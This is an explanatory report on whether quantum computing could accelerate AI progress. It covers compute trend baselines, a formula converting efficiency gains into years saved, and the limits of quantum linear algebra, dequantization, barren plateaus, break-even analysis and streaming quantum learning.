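# Quantum computing, biotechnology and new chip materials as possible accelerants of AI progress

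## What would count as an accelerant, and how to measure one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. That level is most often artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can learn and do any intellectual task a person can, but forecasters also make predictions about less and more capable AI. "Advanced AI" here means AI at whichever level a given forecast is about.

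Most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive extend a few trends. Each year developers put more computing power into their models, spend more money on it, and find software that gets more out of each calculation. Forecasters estimate when these trends will reach the level they think advanced AI requires.

The curves do not account for some technologies. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Biologists grow living neurons on electrodes and map the wiring of animal brains. Materials scientists make transistors from materials other than silicon, and engineers test chips that compute with light or analog currents. A breakthrough in any of these might bring advanced AI sooner than the curves imply.

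The baseline trend is the growth in computing power, software efficiency and spending that would continue without a breakthrough. An accelerant is a development that would bring the forecast date forward compared with that trend. A wild card is a development that is unlikely or hard to date, would matter a lot if it happened, and is not part of the baseline trend. A development can be one without being the other. A war that shut down the world's chip factories would be a wild card, but it would push the date back. If a government suddenly doubled its spending on data centers, that would be an ordinary accelerant. Quantum computers, biotechnology and new chip materials could be both, and the hard part is working out what they would add to a trend that is already fast.

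### What training and running a model consume

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. To process text, a computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that these multiplications dominate AI computing, with only small adjustments to the numbers in between. Multiplying one list by a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. Each multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is a FLOP, the usual unit for the computing used to train a model.

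During training, the computer repeatedly runs text through the model, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, works backward through the matrices to find which way each weight should move, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Running the finished model, called inference, requires only the first step, the forward pass, but the computer must repeat it for every word it generates for every user.

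How fast a chip runs a model depends on more than how fast it does arithmetic. The chip must fetch the model's weights from memory before it can use them, and a large model is split across many chips that must keep exchanging results. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) therefore compares chips on memory and communication as well as on FLOP per second. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li found that the world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6×.

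Memory also limits how many chips anyone can make. High-bandwidth memory, a fast, specialized type, is the most expensive component of an AI chip. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Better transistors would therefore do little for buyers whose chips are held up by a memory shortage.

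The remaining inputs are electricity and people. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, but *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put energy at only 2–6% of the cost of training models such as GPT-4. Chips and staff were the largest costs, followed by the other server parts (15–22%) and the network between machines (9–13%). Electricity can still run short, and where a grid has no spare power, new chips sit unused in warehouses. Research is also an input, so a technology that made researchers more productive could count as an accelerant even if it didn't improve chips.

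### Effective compute

Researchers contribute mainly by improving software. If a new method trains a model to a given level of capability with a third of the computing power, a company that adopts it and keeps its old chips has, in effect, three times as much computing power as before. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it measures the gains from better algorithms and bigger data centers on the same scale.

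Nobody knows the software multiplier well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2–6× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and says that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines software with hardware and puts growth in effective compute for the main phase of training at over 10× a year.

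Analysts can easily count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay of February 2026, describes a company that buys a chip able to calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, then adapts its training software to work with them, which makes training 1.3 times cheaper. This gain can be counted under hardware or software, but counting it under both overstates the growth of effective compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) helps by separating "logical compute", the abstract mathematical work of training a model, from the time, power and hardware needed to carry it out. A new chip material affects only these physical requirements.

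### How fast the baseline moves

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, gives three growth rates that matter for judging an accelerant:

- The computing used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months.
- The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, a doubling every nine months.
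- The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years.

Training compute can grow faster than chip sales because developers can train for longer and use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018, about 4.2× a year, to faster chips (1.41× a year), larger numbers of chips (1.69×) and longer training runs (1.53×). The leading companies' share of the world's chips has also been growing. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power grew more slowly, tripling in 2025. A company can't outgrow the world's stock indefinitely, because its share can't exceed 100%. Growth in chip sales has also slowed. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity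 is doubling every 9 months*, date the 2.5× annual rate from 2024, after a surge in 2023.

The baseline therefore already includes ordinary chip progress, even major inventions. Peake recounts that Google's first tensor processing unit, a chip designed only for neural networks, ran them with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a general-purpose processor. Progress that looks smooth over the long run is uneven over shorter periods. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

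Stacked transistors or a new wiring metal would not count as accelerants if they only supplied the next improvement that the baseline already assumes. The trend may well need them, because one past source of improvement is nearly exhausted. Chip designers have cut the usual number format from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A breakthrough that replaced the old sources as they ran out could be very valuable to the industry without shortening any AI timeline.

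### From a gain to a number of years

A claim such as "ten times more efficient" says nothing about dates until someone converts it. Let C be the compute available today and g its growth factor per year, so that after t years the trend supplies C × g^t. Suppose that advanced AI needs an amount N. The trend gets there after T years, where C × g^T = N, and so

T = ln(N/C) / ln(g).

Now let a breakthrough multiply the supply by k, once, with growth continuing at the old rate from the higher level. The supply reaches N when k × C × g^t = N, which happens after ln(N/C)/ln(g) − ln(k)/ln(g) years. The difference between the two dates is

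years gained = ln(k) / ln(g).

The result doesn't depend on N or C, so we can calculate how many years a k-fold gain saves without knowing how much compute advanced AI requires. Estimates of that requirement vary widely between timeline models. The result does assume that compute determines when advanced AI arrives.

On Epoch AI's three trends, the formula gives the following.

| One-off gain | Training compute (5× a year) | Computing power of chips sold (2.5× a year) | Chip performance per dollar (1.49× a year) |
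|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 months | 5 months | 1.0 year |
| 2-fold | 5 months | 9 months | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 5.0 years | 11.5 years |
| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 7.5 years | 17.3 years |

The logarithm is unkind to large claims. A hundredfold gain is worth only twice as many years as a tenfold one.

The columns differ by a factor of four because they answer different questions. A chip that does ten times as much per dollar is 5.8 years ahead of other chips. It does not follow that it brings AI forward by 5.8 years, since developers would have spent those years buying more chips and running them longer, and on the training-compute trend they reach the same tenfold increase in 1.4 years. Which column applies depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the largest training runs can keep growing at their recent pace,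 it is the 5× column. Once the leading companies have absorbed most of the world's chips, their growth falls toward that of chip production. And if investors lost patience and budgets stopped rising, better chips would be nearly the only source of growth left, and the same invention would be worth several times as many years. An accelerant matters most in a world where the baseline has stalled. (The 5.8 years is itself soft: Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in performance per dollar, 36% to 66% a year, makes it anything from 4.5 to 7.5.)

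If software improves 10× a year regardless of hardware, effective compute grows 50× a year, and a tenfold hardware gain brings progress forward by only seven months. But software gains may depend on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the efficiency gains it measured to two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was a correction to the balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

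If most software progress is like that, extra compute also brings extra software efficiency. Suppose efficiency rises as compute to the power a. The breakthrough's gain is then (1 + a) × ln(k), and yearly growth is (1 + a) × ln(g). The (1 + a) factors cancel, so a tenfold gain is again worth 1.4 years. This can't be settled yet, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. A tenfold gain seems to be worth between seven months and a year and a half, as long as training compute keeps growing at its present pace.

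New hardware never delivers its full gain at once, although the estimates so far assume it does. If a tenfold gain phases in evenly over ten years, it adds about 26% a year to the supply of computing power. A supply that was growing 2.5× a year would then grow about 3.15× a year, and would reach 98 times today's level in four years instead of five. That saves one year, whereas an immediate tenfold jump would have saved 2.5. Partial adoption also reduces the gain. If the new chip does ten times as much per dollar but receives only a tenth of the spending, total computing power rises by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9, which saves eight months on the same trend.

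### Four premises

The claim that a breakthrough would shorten AI timelines is really four claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. The technology helps with something that limits AI.
2. Its gain survives comparison with conventional chips, the digital silicon processors that train and run today's models, which will themselves have improved.
3. Industry can produce it in quantity.
4. It arrives before advanced AI does without it.

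How much a technology helps with a real limit depends partly on the share of the work or cost it affects. If a device speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, the whole job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. A device that does half the work a thousand times faster makes the whole job only about twice as fast, which is equivalent to five months of growth on the training-compute trend. The same applies to costs. Free electricity would cut the cost of training by at most 6%, which is energy's share, and that is equivalent to about two weeks on the same trend. But if power is physically scarce, a chip that did ten times the computing per watt would allow ten times the computing on the same grid connection. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a technology that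 increased supply could help.

Many laboratory results don't hold up against conventional chips, because the press release compares the prototype with the chips of its own year and those chips keep improving. At an improvement rate of 1.49× a year, a tenfold lead in performance per dollar lasts 5.8 years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, so the GB300 would be nearly four times as cost-effective as an invention that beat the P100 tenfold that year and never improved.

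A device that exists only in dozens, however remarkable, falls far short of the standard for quantity, because AI chips are made by the million. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025, nearly all made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC. The largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

An accelerant can save no more than the time between its deployment and the date advanced AI would have arrived without it. If the trend alone would bring advanced AI in 2032 and the new hardware enters data centers in 2031, it can save at most a year, whether k is ten or ten thousand. If the hardware arrives in 2033, it saves nothing. Deployment also comes later than the announcement, because Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and the chips must be made first. If timelines are short,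 an accelerant can therefore save little time, unless AI itself speeds up the development of new hardware.

### An early catalogue

*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists many things that might happen before advanced AI and change the situation into which it arrives. Kokotajlo wrote it for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and tagged the entries that might affect timelines. The list gives nine routes to faster computing hardware, including optical computing, brain-like "neuromorphic" chips, quantum computing and carbon nanotube transistors. Other entries cover high-resolution brain scanning, neural tissue grown in a dish and connected to computers, and genetic changes to human abilities. The list also includes a stagnation in hardware, which would make AI arrive later.

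Most of the technologies that people now propose as accelerants were on that list, and at least one entry has since come into commercial use in AI. Wafer-scale chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer, were one of the nine hardware routes, and Cerebras, which makes them, now runs models for OpenAI.

Kokotajlo's list provides almost no evidence about how likely its entries are. He called it "fundamentally a fun speculative brainstorm". A button on the page generates a random future from the probabilities the reader enters, treating the events as independent, and Kokotajlo wrote that he had spent a few seconds on each of the preset values. He selected entries for being plausible and relevant and erred on the side of inclusion, so an entry could get in without anyone having checked it against the progress of ordinary chips or asked who would manufacture it. For quantum computing, the only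 support he cited was a line from Google's research page saying the company thought the technology "will help us develop the innovations of tomorrow, including AI".

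## Quantum speedups and the work that AI training requires

Google's research page gives no mechanism for its claim. The usual argument that quantum computers will speed up AI rests on linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Training and running a model consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and quantum computers can do some linear algebra in exponentially fewer steps. An algorithm from 2008 gives the argument some support, but the argument fails because of limits on what a quantum computer can do with the numbers stored in it.

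### Qubits and interference

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can also be in a superposition, a combination of the two. Two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1, describe the qubit's state. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, and ends the superposition. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative.

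A register of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A 50-qubit register has about 10^15 amplitudes, but measuring it yields only 50 bits.

A programmer can put a quantum computer's register into an equal superposition of all possible answers and check every one in a single pass. But measuring the register then returns one candidate at random, which is no better than guessing. It is therefore misleading to describe a quantum computer as trying all the answers at once, as popular accounts often do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrects this idea above every post on his blog, including *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026).

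Quantum speedups rely on interference. For example, one operation turns 0 into a superposition of 0 and 1 with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2, and turns 1 into the same superposition with a minus sign on the second amplitude. If this operation is applied twice to a qubit that starts at 0, two paths lead to the outcome 1, with amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, and they cancel. The two paths to 0 have amplitudes of +1/2 each, which add up to 1, so a measurement is certain to give 0. Measuring the qubit between the two steps would have made the final result random. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to make the paths to wrong answers cancel in this way without knowing the right answer, and people have found out how to do this for only some problems.

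### How much faster

The size of a speedup depends on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers that needs exponentially fewer steps than any known conventional method. It works because factoring can be turned into finding how often a sequence repeats, and interference is an effective way to detect that repetition.

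Lov Grover's search algorithm doesn't need a pattern, but its speedup is much smaller. Suppose that one item in a list of N is marked and the only way to find it is to check items individually. A conventional computer needs N/2 checks on average. Grover's algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/√N on every item. Each round flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which raises the marked item's amplitude by about 2/√N. After roughly 0.8 × √N rounds, nearly all the probability is on the marked item. A list of a million items takes about 800 rounds instead of 500,000 checks. This is a quadratic speedup, and mathematicians proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do exponentially better at this kind of search.

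A quantum computer offers almost no speedup on some tasks. To determine whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of ones, it must query the string N/2 times, compared with N times for an ordinary computer. Producing a list of N numbers takes N steps on any machine because each number must be written down.

The algorithm behind hopes that quantum computing will speed up AI is HHL, named after its inventors, Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008) addresses one of the most common problems in science, which is to find the list of numbers x for which Ax = b, given a matrix A and a list of numbers b. Just writing out a solution with N unknowns takes N steps. HHL instead stores the N numbers in b as the amplitudes of about log₂ N qubits, so 30 qubits can hold a billion of them.

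Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, a matrix only stretches or shrinks a list by some factor, the eigenvalue. The equations can be solved by dividing b's component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue. HHL lets the qubits evolve under A for a superposition of times, which labels each component of b with its eigenvalue. It then rotates an extra qubit by an amount that depends on one over the eigenvalue, erases the labels and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to the solution x. Otherwise, the algorithm has to be run again.

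The running time grows roughly as

log(N) × s² × κ² / ε,

where s is the number of nonzero entries in each row of A, ε is the error that the user will accept, and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A good conventional method takes about N × s × √κ steps, times a factor that grows only slowly as the error shrinks. HHL is exponentially better in N, and it is worse in everything else.

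### From linear algebra to AI

Neural networks and HHL both use linear algebra, but of different kinds. Running a network means multiplying by known matrices, and so does the usual way of training one. Neither requires solving a system of equations, which is what HHL does. Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, looked for a quantum algorithm to match each step of building a model. For multiplying two full N × N matrices, they found one that takes about N²/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error, against N³ for the textbook method. When N is 10,000 and a rough answer will do, the quantum algorithm takes up to 10,000 times fewer steps. But they estimate that a quantum computer is about 10^13 times slower for the same money, because its operations are slow, error correction adds more of them, and a graphics chip does many calculations in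 parallel.

Even the theoretical quantum lead has shrunk. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible conventional method for large matrices takes about N^2.25 steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, called this result the answer to a central mystery of algorithms since the 1960s. The quantum lead over that method is a factor of about N^0.25, or ten when N is 10,000. The comparison with N³ is still the practical one, since software seldom uses even the older fast methods.

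HHL and later algorithms based on it could offer much larger speedups than this, but only under certain conditions. Aaronson set out those conditions in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, which *Nature Physics* published in April 2015 as *Read the fine print*.

The numbers in b must be loaded into the qubits quickly, because the exponential gain disappears if loading takes a number of steps proportional to N or to any fixed power of N. Most proposals assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would store ordinary numbers and let a quantum computer read many addresses at once in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues describe this technology as underdeveloped. It would also have to be passive, with no separate processor for each stored number, because that many processors could solve the equations about as fast without a quantum computer. The numbers in b must also be fairly even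 in size. If one could be far larger than the rest, HHL would work as a search algorithm far faster than Grover's, which is impossible.

Aaronson himself raises the fair objection that people who analyze conventional algorithms usually ignore the delays of ordinary memory too. But the difference in scale is large. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) calculated that a hypothetical quantum computer of the coming decades, with 10,000 logical qubits (reliable qubits each encoded in many physical ones), could take in about 1 gigabit of data per second. A single conventional chip already takes in 10,000 gigabits per second. DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 685 billion weights, occupies about 5.5 trillion bits at eight bits per weight. Reading the weights once would take that quantum computer an hour and a half, and the conventional chip about half a second.

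A quantum computer can sometimes calculate its input numbers from a formula instead of loading them. This works for some problems in physics, but not for training on internet text, which no known formula can produce.

HHL also runs fast only when each row of the matrix has few nonzero entries, but a typical weight matrix in a language model has thousands of entries per row, nearly all of them nonzero. The condition number, κ, must also stay small as the problem grows. If κ grows in proportion to N, the speedup disappears. Harrow and colleagues showed that this dependence probably cannot be removed, because removing it would let quantum computers solve other problems implausibly fast. The dependence on precision was easier to reduce. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) gives a version in which extra digits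 of accuracy in the final quantum state require little extra computation.

Reading out HHL's answer is difficult because the algorithm leaves the solution spread over the amplitudes of a few qubits, and a measurement reveals only a little about it. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a problem in which every unknown is either 1 or −1, where repeated runs allow an estimate of what fraction are −1. To learn all N values, a user must run the whole procedure at least N times. This is no obstacle for a scientist who wants one average, but AI training has to produce the full list of weights. Gundlach and colleagues examined one proposed method whose training time could grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. It returns the answers a trained network would give but never the weights, so a company could not copy the result onto ordinary chips and serve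 it to users.

By 2015, Aaronson knew of one attempt to develop an application of HHL and check every condition. The application was to calculate how objects scatter radio waves. The researchers used smooth shapes so that the quantum computer could calculate the matrix itself, and they sought only a few properties of the solution. They still could not rule out a conventional algorithm that would do the same limited calculation nearly as fast.

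### When a conventional algorithm catches up

That last concern applies widely. A fair comparison is between HHL and the best conventional method for estimating the same limited property of the same special matrix, which may be much faster than a method that solves any linear system in full.

Aaronson's example was a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups a new data point belongs to. For m examples with n numbers each, it takes about log(mn)/ε steps to reach an error of ε, which its inventors presented as an exponential speedup. But the simple way of loading the data works only if the numbers are fairly even in size, and in that case an ordinary computer can estimate the same quantity in about log(mn)/ε² steps by picking a few of the numbers at random. For an error of 1%, the quantum computer needs a hundred times fewer steps, whatever the size of the dataset.

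In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, eliminated the exponential advantage of one of the best candidates for a useful quantum speedup in machine learning. The task was to recommend products from a huge, incomplete table of users and purchases. The quantum algorithm relied on the table having low rank, meaning roughly that a few types of taste explain most purchases. It also assumed a data structure from which a quantum computer could load the table quickly. Tang noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer draw entries at random, with larger entries more likely to be drawn. A modest sample is enough to build a small table that behaves like the full one, and to recommend products from it. Her algorithm was only polynomially slower than the quantum one.

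Researchers call this dequantization. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019), Tang asks how to fairly compare an algorithm whose input and output are quantum states with one that uses ordinary numbers for both. Her approach is to let the conventional algorithm sample from the data. A later paper of hers extended the method to other learning algorithms. A physicist's blog post about it, *a setback for quantum machine learning* (2021), treats such sampling as the counterpart of QRAM.

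Dequantization works well for low-rank matrices, but HHL also handles sparse matrices of high rank. Harrow and colleagues showed how to rewrite any quantum calculation, including Shor's algorithm, as a system of equations for HHL to solve. A conventional method that always matched HHL's speed could therefore efficiently simulate every quantum computer, which hardly anyone believes is possible. The rewritten equations are very artificial, however, and none comes from a machine-learning problem.

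### Quantum circuits that learn

Some researchers train a quantum circuit instead of speeding up existing networks. The circuit's operations have adjustable angles, which take the place of weights. A quantum computer runs the circuit, an ordinary computer uses the measurements to adjust the angles slightly, and the cycle repeats. *Quantum machine learning* (Žunkovič, 2025) describes this design, the variational quantum circuit, as a quantum version of a neural network. The circuit needs no QRAM if the input is small.

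Training depends on gradients, which measure how much the result would improve if one angle changed slightly. In a deep circuit that starts with random angles, the gradients typically shrink exponentially as the number of qubits, n, grows. The space of 2^n amplitudes is so large that changing any single angle hardly affects the average outcome. Physicists call this a barren plateau because the surface being optimized is nearly flat, so the gradients give little indication of how to adjust the angles.

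Each run of the circuit gives one random outcome, so distinguishing a gradient of size g from zero takes about 1/g² runs. If g shrinks as 2^(−n/2), where n is the number of qubits, that comes to about 2^n runs. A 50-qubit circuit would need about 10^15 runs to do this for a single angle, which would take about 36,000 years at a millisecond per run. In an ordinary neural network, backpropagation computes the gradients of all the weights in a single backward pass.

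Designers can avoid barren plateaus with shallow circuits, or by building in symmetries that keep the calculation in a small part of the full space, but an ordinary computer can often track that part too. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a review from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, warn that in some cases the models that are easiest to train may also be the easiest to simulate. This does not always hold. The same review cites a generative model that researchers have proved, and shown by experiment, can be trained and is still beyond conventional computers. According to the review, it remains hard to establish an advantage on a real-world problem.

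### The break-even time

Most of the quantum speedups that apply broadly, including those for search and optimization, are quadratic like Grover's. These have a different weakness, which simple arithmetic brings out. Suppose that a quantum computer needs M steps for a job that takes a conventional computer M² steps. Let t_q be the time for one quantum step and t_c the time for one conventional step. The quantum computer then takes M × t_q and the conventional one M² × t_c. They tie when M = t_q/t_c, and at that point both have been running for

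break-even time = t_q² / t_c.

If a quantum step takes a millisecond and a conventional step takes a nanosecond, their ratio M is a million and the break-even time is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The conventional computer is faster on any job shorter than that.

That break-even time assumes a single conventional processor. Search is easy to divide up, and using a million processors makes the break-even time a million times longer, about 32 years. The quantum computer's speed advantage grows in proportion to M, so a job that it finished ten times faster than the conventional processors would take it 320 years.

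*Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) uses estimates for real hardware to calculate how long a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup must run to break even with conventional processors. It assumes that a basic logic operation on error-corrected superconducting qubits takes 170 microseconds, and that a useful step needs at least 100 of these, or 17 milliseconds. A conventional processor does the equivalent step in 33 nanoseconds or less. The break-even time is 2.4 hours against one processor, about a year against 3,000, and 280 years against a million.

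These assumptions favored the quantum computer. For a more realistic case, they used simulated annealing, a standard optimization method that makes random changes to a candidate solution and accepts fewer bad changes over time. On a problem with 512 variables, a quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and a conventional one takes 7 nanoseconds. They also considered larger quantum speedups, in which M quantum steps would replace M³ or M⁴ conventional ones.

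| Speedup | Against one processor | Against a thousand | Against a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (M²) | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic (M³) | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic (M⁴) | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The last row is encouraging, but researchers know few quartic speedups, and for simulated annealing itself Babbush and colleagues don't expect one.

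Faster quantum hardware would help a good deal, because the break-even time falls with the square of the quantum computer's speed. Against a thousand conventional processors, hardware ten times faster would cut the break-even time in the annealing example from 880 years to 8.8 years, and hardware a thousand times faster would cut it to under eight hours. According to the paper, a thousandfold improvement would probably require its own breakthrough. Conventional computing is also growing. If the number of conventional processors available for a job rises 2.5× a year, as the computing power of AI chips sold has, quantum operations must get about 1.6× faster each year to keep the break-even time constant.

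Hoefler and colleagues fixed the running time at about two weeks and calculated how complex each step could be if the quantum computer was to be faster than a conventional chip. They compared it with a single purpose-built chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. With a quadratic speedup, each step could contain at most 68 of the simplest logical operations, or a fifth of one 16-bit multiplication, which is too little for any useful calculation. A cubic speedup allows about 46,000 multiplications per step, and a quartic one 2.8 million. The two studies reach the same conclusion about quadratic speedups from different assumptions, which is some reason to trust it. Both would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for Grover-type methods to matter soon.

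A developer could in principle use Grover search to choose the settings for a training run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this would be worthwhile only for a search over about 10^24 combinations, and the largest such search they know of in deep learning covered several hundred. They also see no practical gain for attention, the part of a transformer that compares each word with all the others.

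Exponential speedups easily pass the same test, as long as the computation needs little input and output data. Hoefler and colleagues therefore expect the first practical uses in chemistry and materials science, where a short description of a molecule can require an enormous calculation. These uses could help AI only indirectly, for instance through research on better chip materials.

### Problems without structure

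All the large speedups so far exploit some special feature of the problem. Researchers did not know whether a quantum computer could also be exponentially faster on inputs with no special feature. If so, it might have been useful on almost any kind of data.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s, implied that quantum computers could not achieve exponential speedups on problems without special structure, at least for yes-or-no questions. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on November 6, 2026, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof by the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

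The theorem is about how many times a computer has to look at its input, a string of N bits. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T looks, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, with degree at most 2T. This is also why a quantum computer needs N/2 looks to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, since the polynomial for that question has degree N. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that in any such polynomial, unless its value is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on the result. If they are right, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by finding the influential bit, reading it, putting its value into the polynomial, and repeating. Once no influential bit remains, the polynomial is almost constant, and its value gives roughly the quantum computer's probability of answering yes. For all but a small fraction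 of input strings, the number of looks this takes grows only as a fixed power of T.

So a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the input only if the input has a rare pattern. Smaller speedups, such as Grover's, remain possible without one. For black-box problems of this kind in which every input has a definite answer, earlier work had shown that the quantum speedup is at most a fourth power. Babbush and colleagues calculate that speedups start to be practical at about that size.

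When some commentators announced that the theorem meant the end of quantum computing, Aaronson replied that it rules out only a class of speedups that most experts never expected to exist. The theorem doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm, whose input has a rare pattern, or to most simulations of molecules, which don't work by looking things up in an input. The restriction to yes-or-no questions also matters, because in 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem on random inputs with an exponential quantum speedup.

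Conventional algorithms can also exploit structure. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of three-part conditions, called clauses. Plain Grover search takes about 2^(n/2) steps to solve it. In October 2026, OpenAI found a conventional algorithm that is faster for large enough n, based on the running time given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This makes no practical difference, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is equivalent to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

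The text and images that train AI models are far from random, so the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem doesn't settle whether a quantum computer could use the patterns in them. The theorem also counts only how many times a computer reads the input, not the other resources it can run short of. Tomašev and colleagues point to recent work, including a method called quantum oracle sketching, on machine learning advantages that quantum computers would keep even if they turned out to be no faster than ordinary ones.

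## Whether a small quantum computer can learn from large datasets

Quantum oracle sketching saves memory rather than time. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) proved that a quantum computer with very few qubits can do certain machine-learning tasks for which a conventional computer needs exponentially more memory. This is the strongest recent case for quantum machine learning on ordinary data because it overcomes two obstacles that defeated most earlier proposals. The method needs no QRAM to load the data, and it produces a small file that an ordinary computer can use to make predictions.

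### One small rotation per sample

The method is for data that arrive as a stream. A machine receives one randomly chosen sample at a time, updates its memory and throws the sample away. In the simplest case, the data are the values of a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each of N items, such as whether each of N customers has canceled a subscription. Each sample consists of one item, x, and its value, f(x).

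Most quantum algorithms take in data through queries. A typical query flips the sign of the amplitude of every item for which f(x) = 1, all in one operation. Zhao and colleagues build this operation gradually. Amplitudes are complex numbers, which can turn through an angle like the hand of a clock, and half a turn changes the sign. The procedure for one query is as follows:

1. The user chooses a number of samples, M.
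2. When a sample with f(x) = 1 arrives, the quantum computer turns the amplitude of item x by 180° × N/M and leaves all the others alone. When f(x) = 0, it does nothing.
3. The computer discards the sample and waits for the next.
4. After M samples, each item has come up about M/N times, so every amplitude with f(x) = 1 has turned by about 180°.

With a million items and 100 million samples, each turn is 1.8° and each item comes up about 100 times.

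Some items come up more often than others by chance, so some amplitudes rotate too far and others not far enough. For random rotations in general, the resulting error scales as N²/M, where M is the number of samples, so a single query would take about N² samples, which would cancel any quantum advantage. In this procedure, rotations for different items act on different amplitudes, so their errors don't compound. The error ε is only about N/M, so one query takes about N/ε samples.

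A useful algorithm makes many queries, and their errors add up. If it makes Q queries and the total error must stay below ε, each query can contribute only ε/Q, which takes N × Q/ε samples. The whole algorithm needs Q times as many:

M ≈ N × Q² / ε.

Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the Q² scaling. Each query uses up its own batch of samples, as *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) points out. The same approach works for noisy data and for the vectors and matrices that quantum linear algebra requires. If the stream repeats data, the number of samples needed rises in proportion to the repetition.

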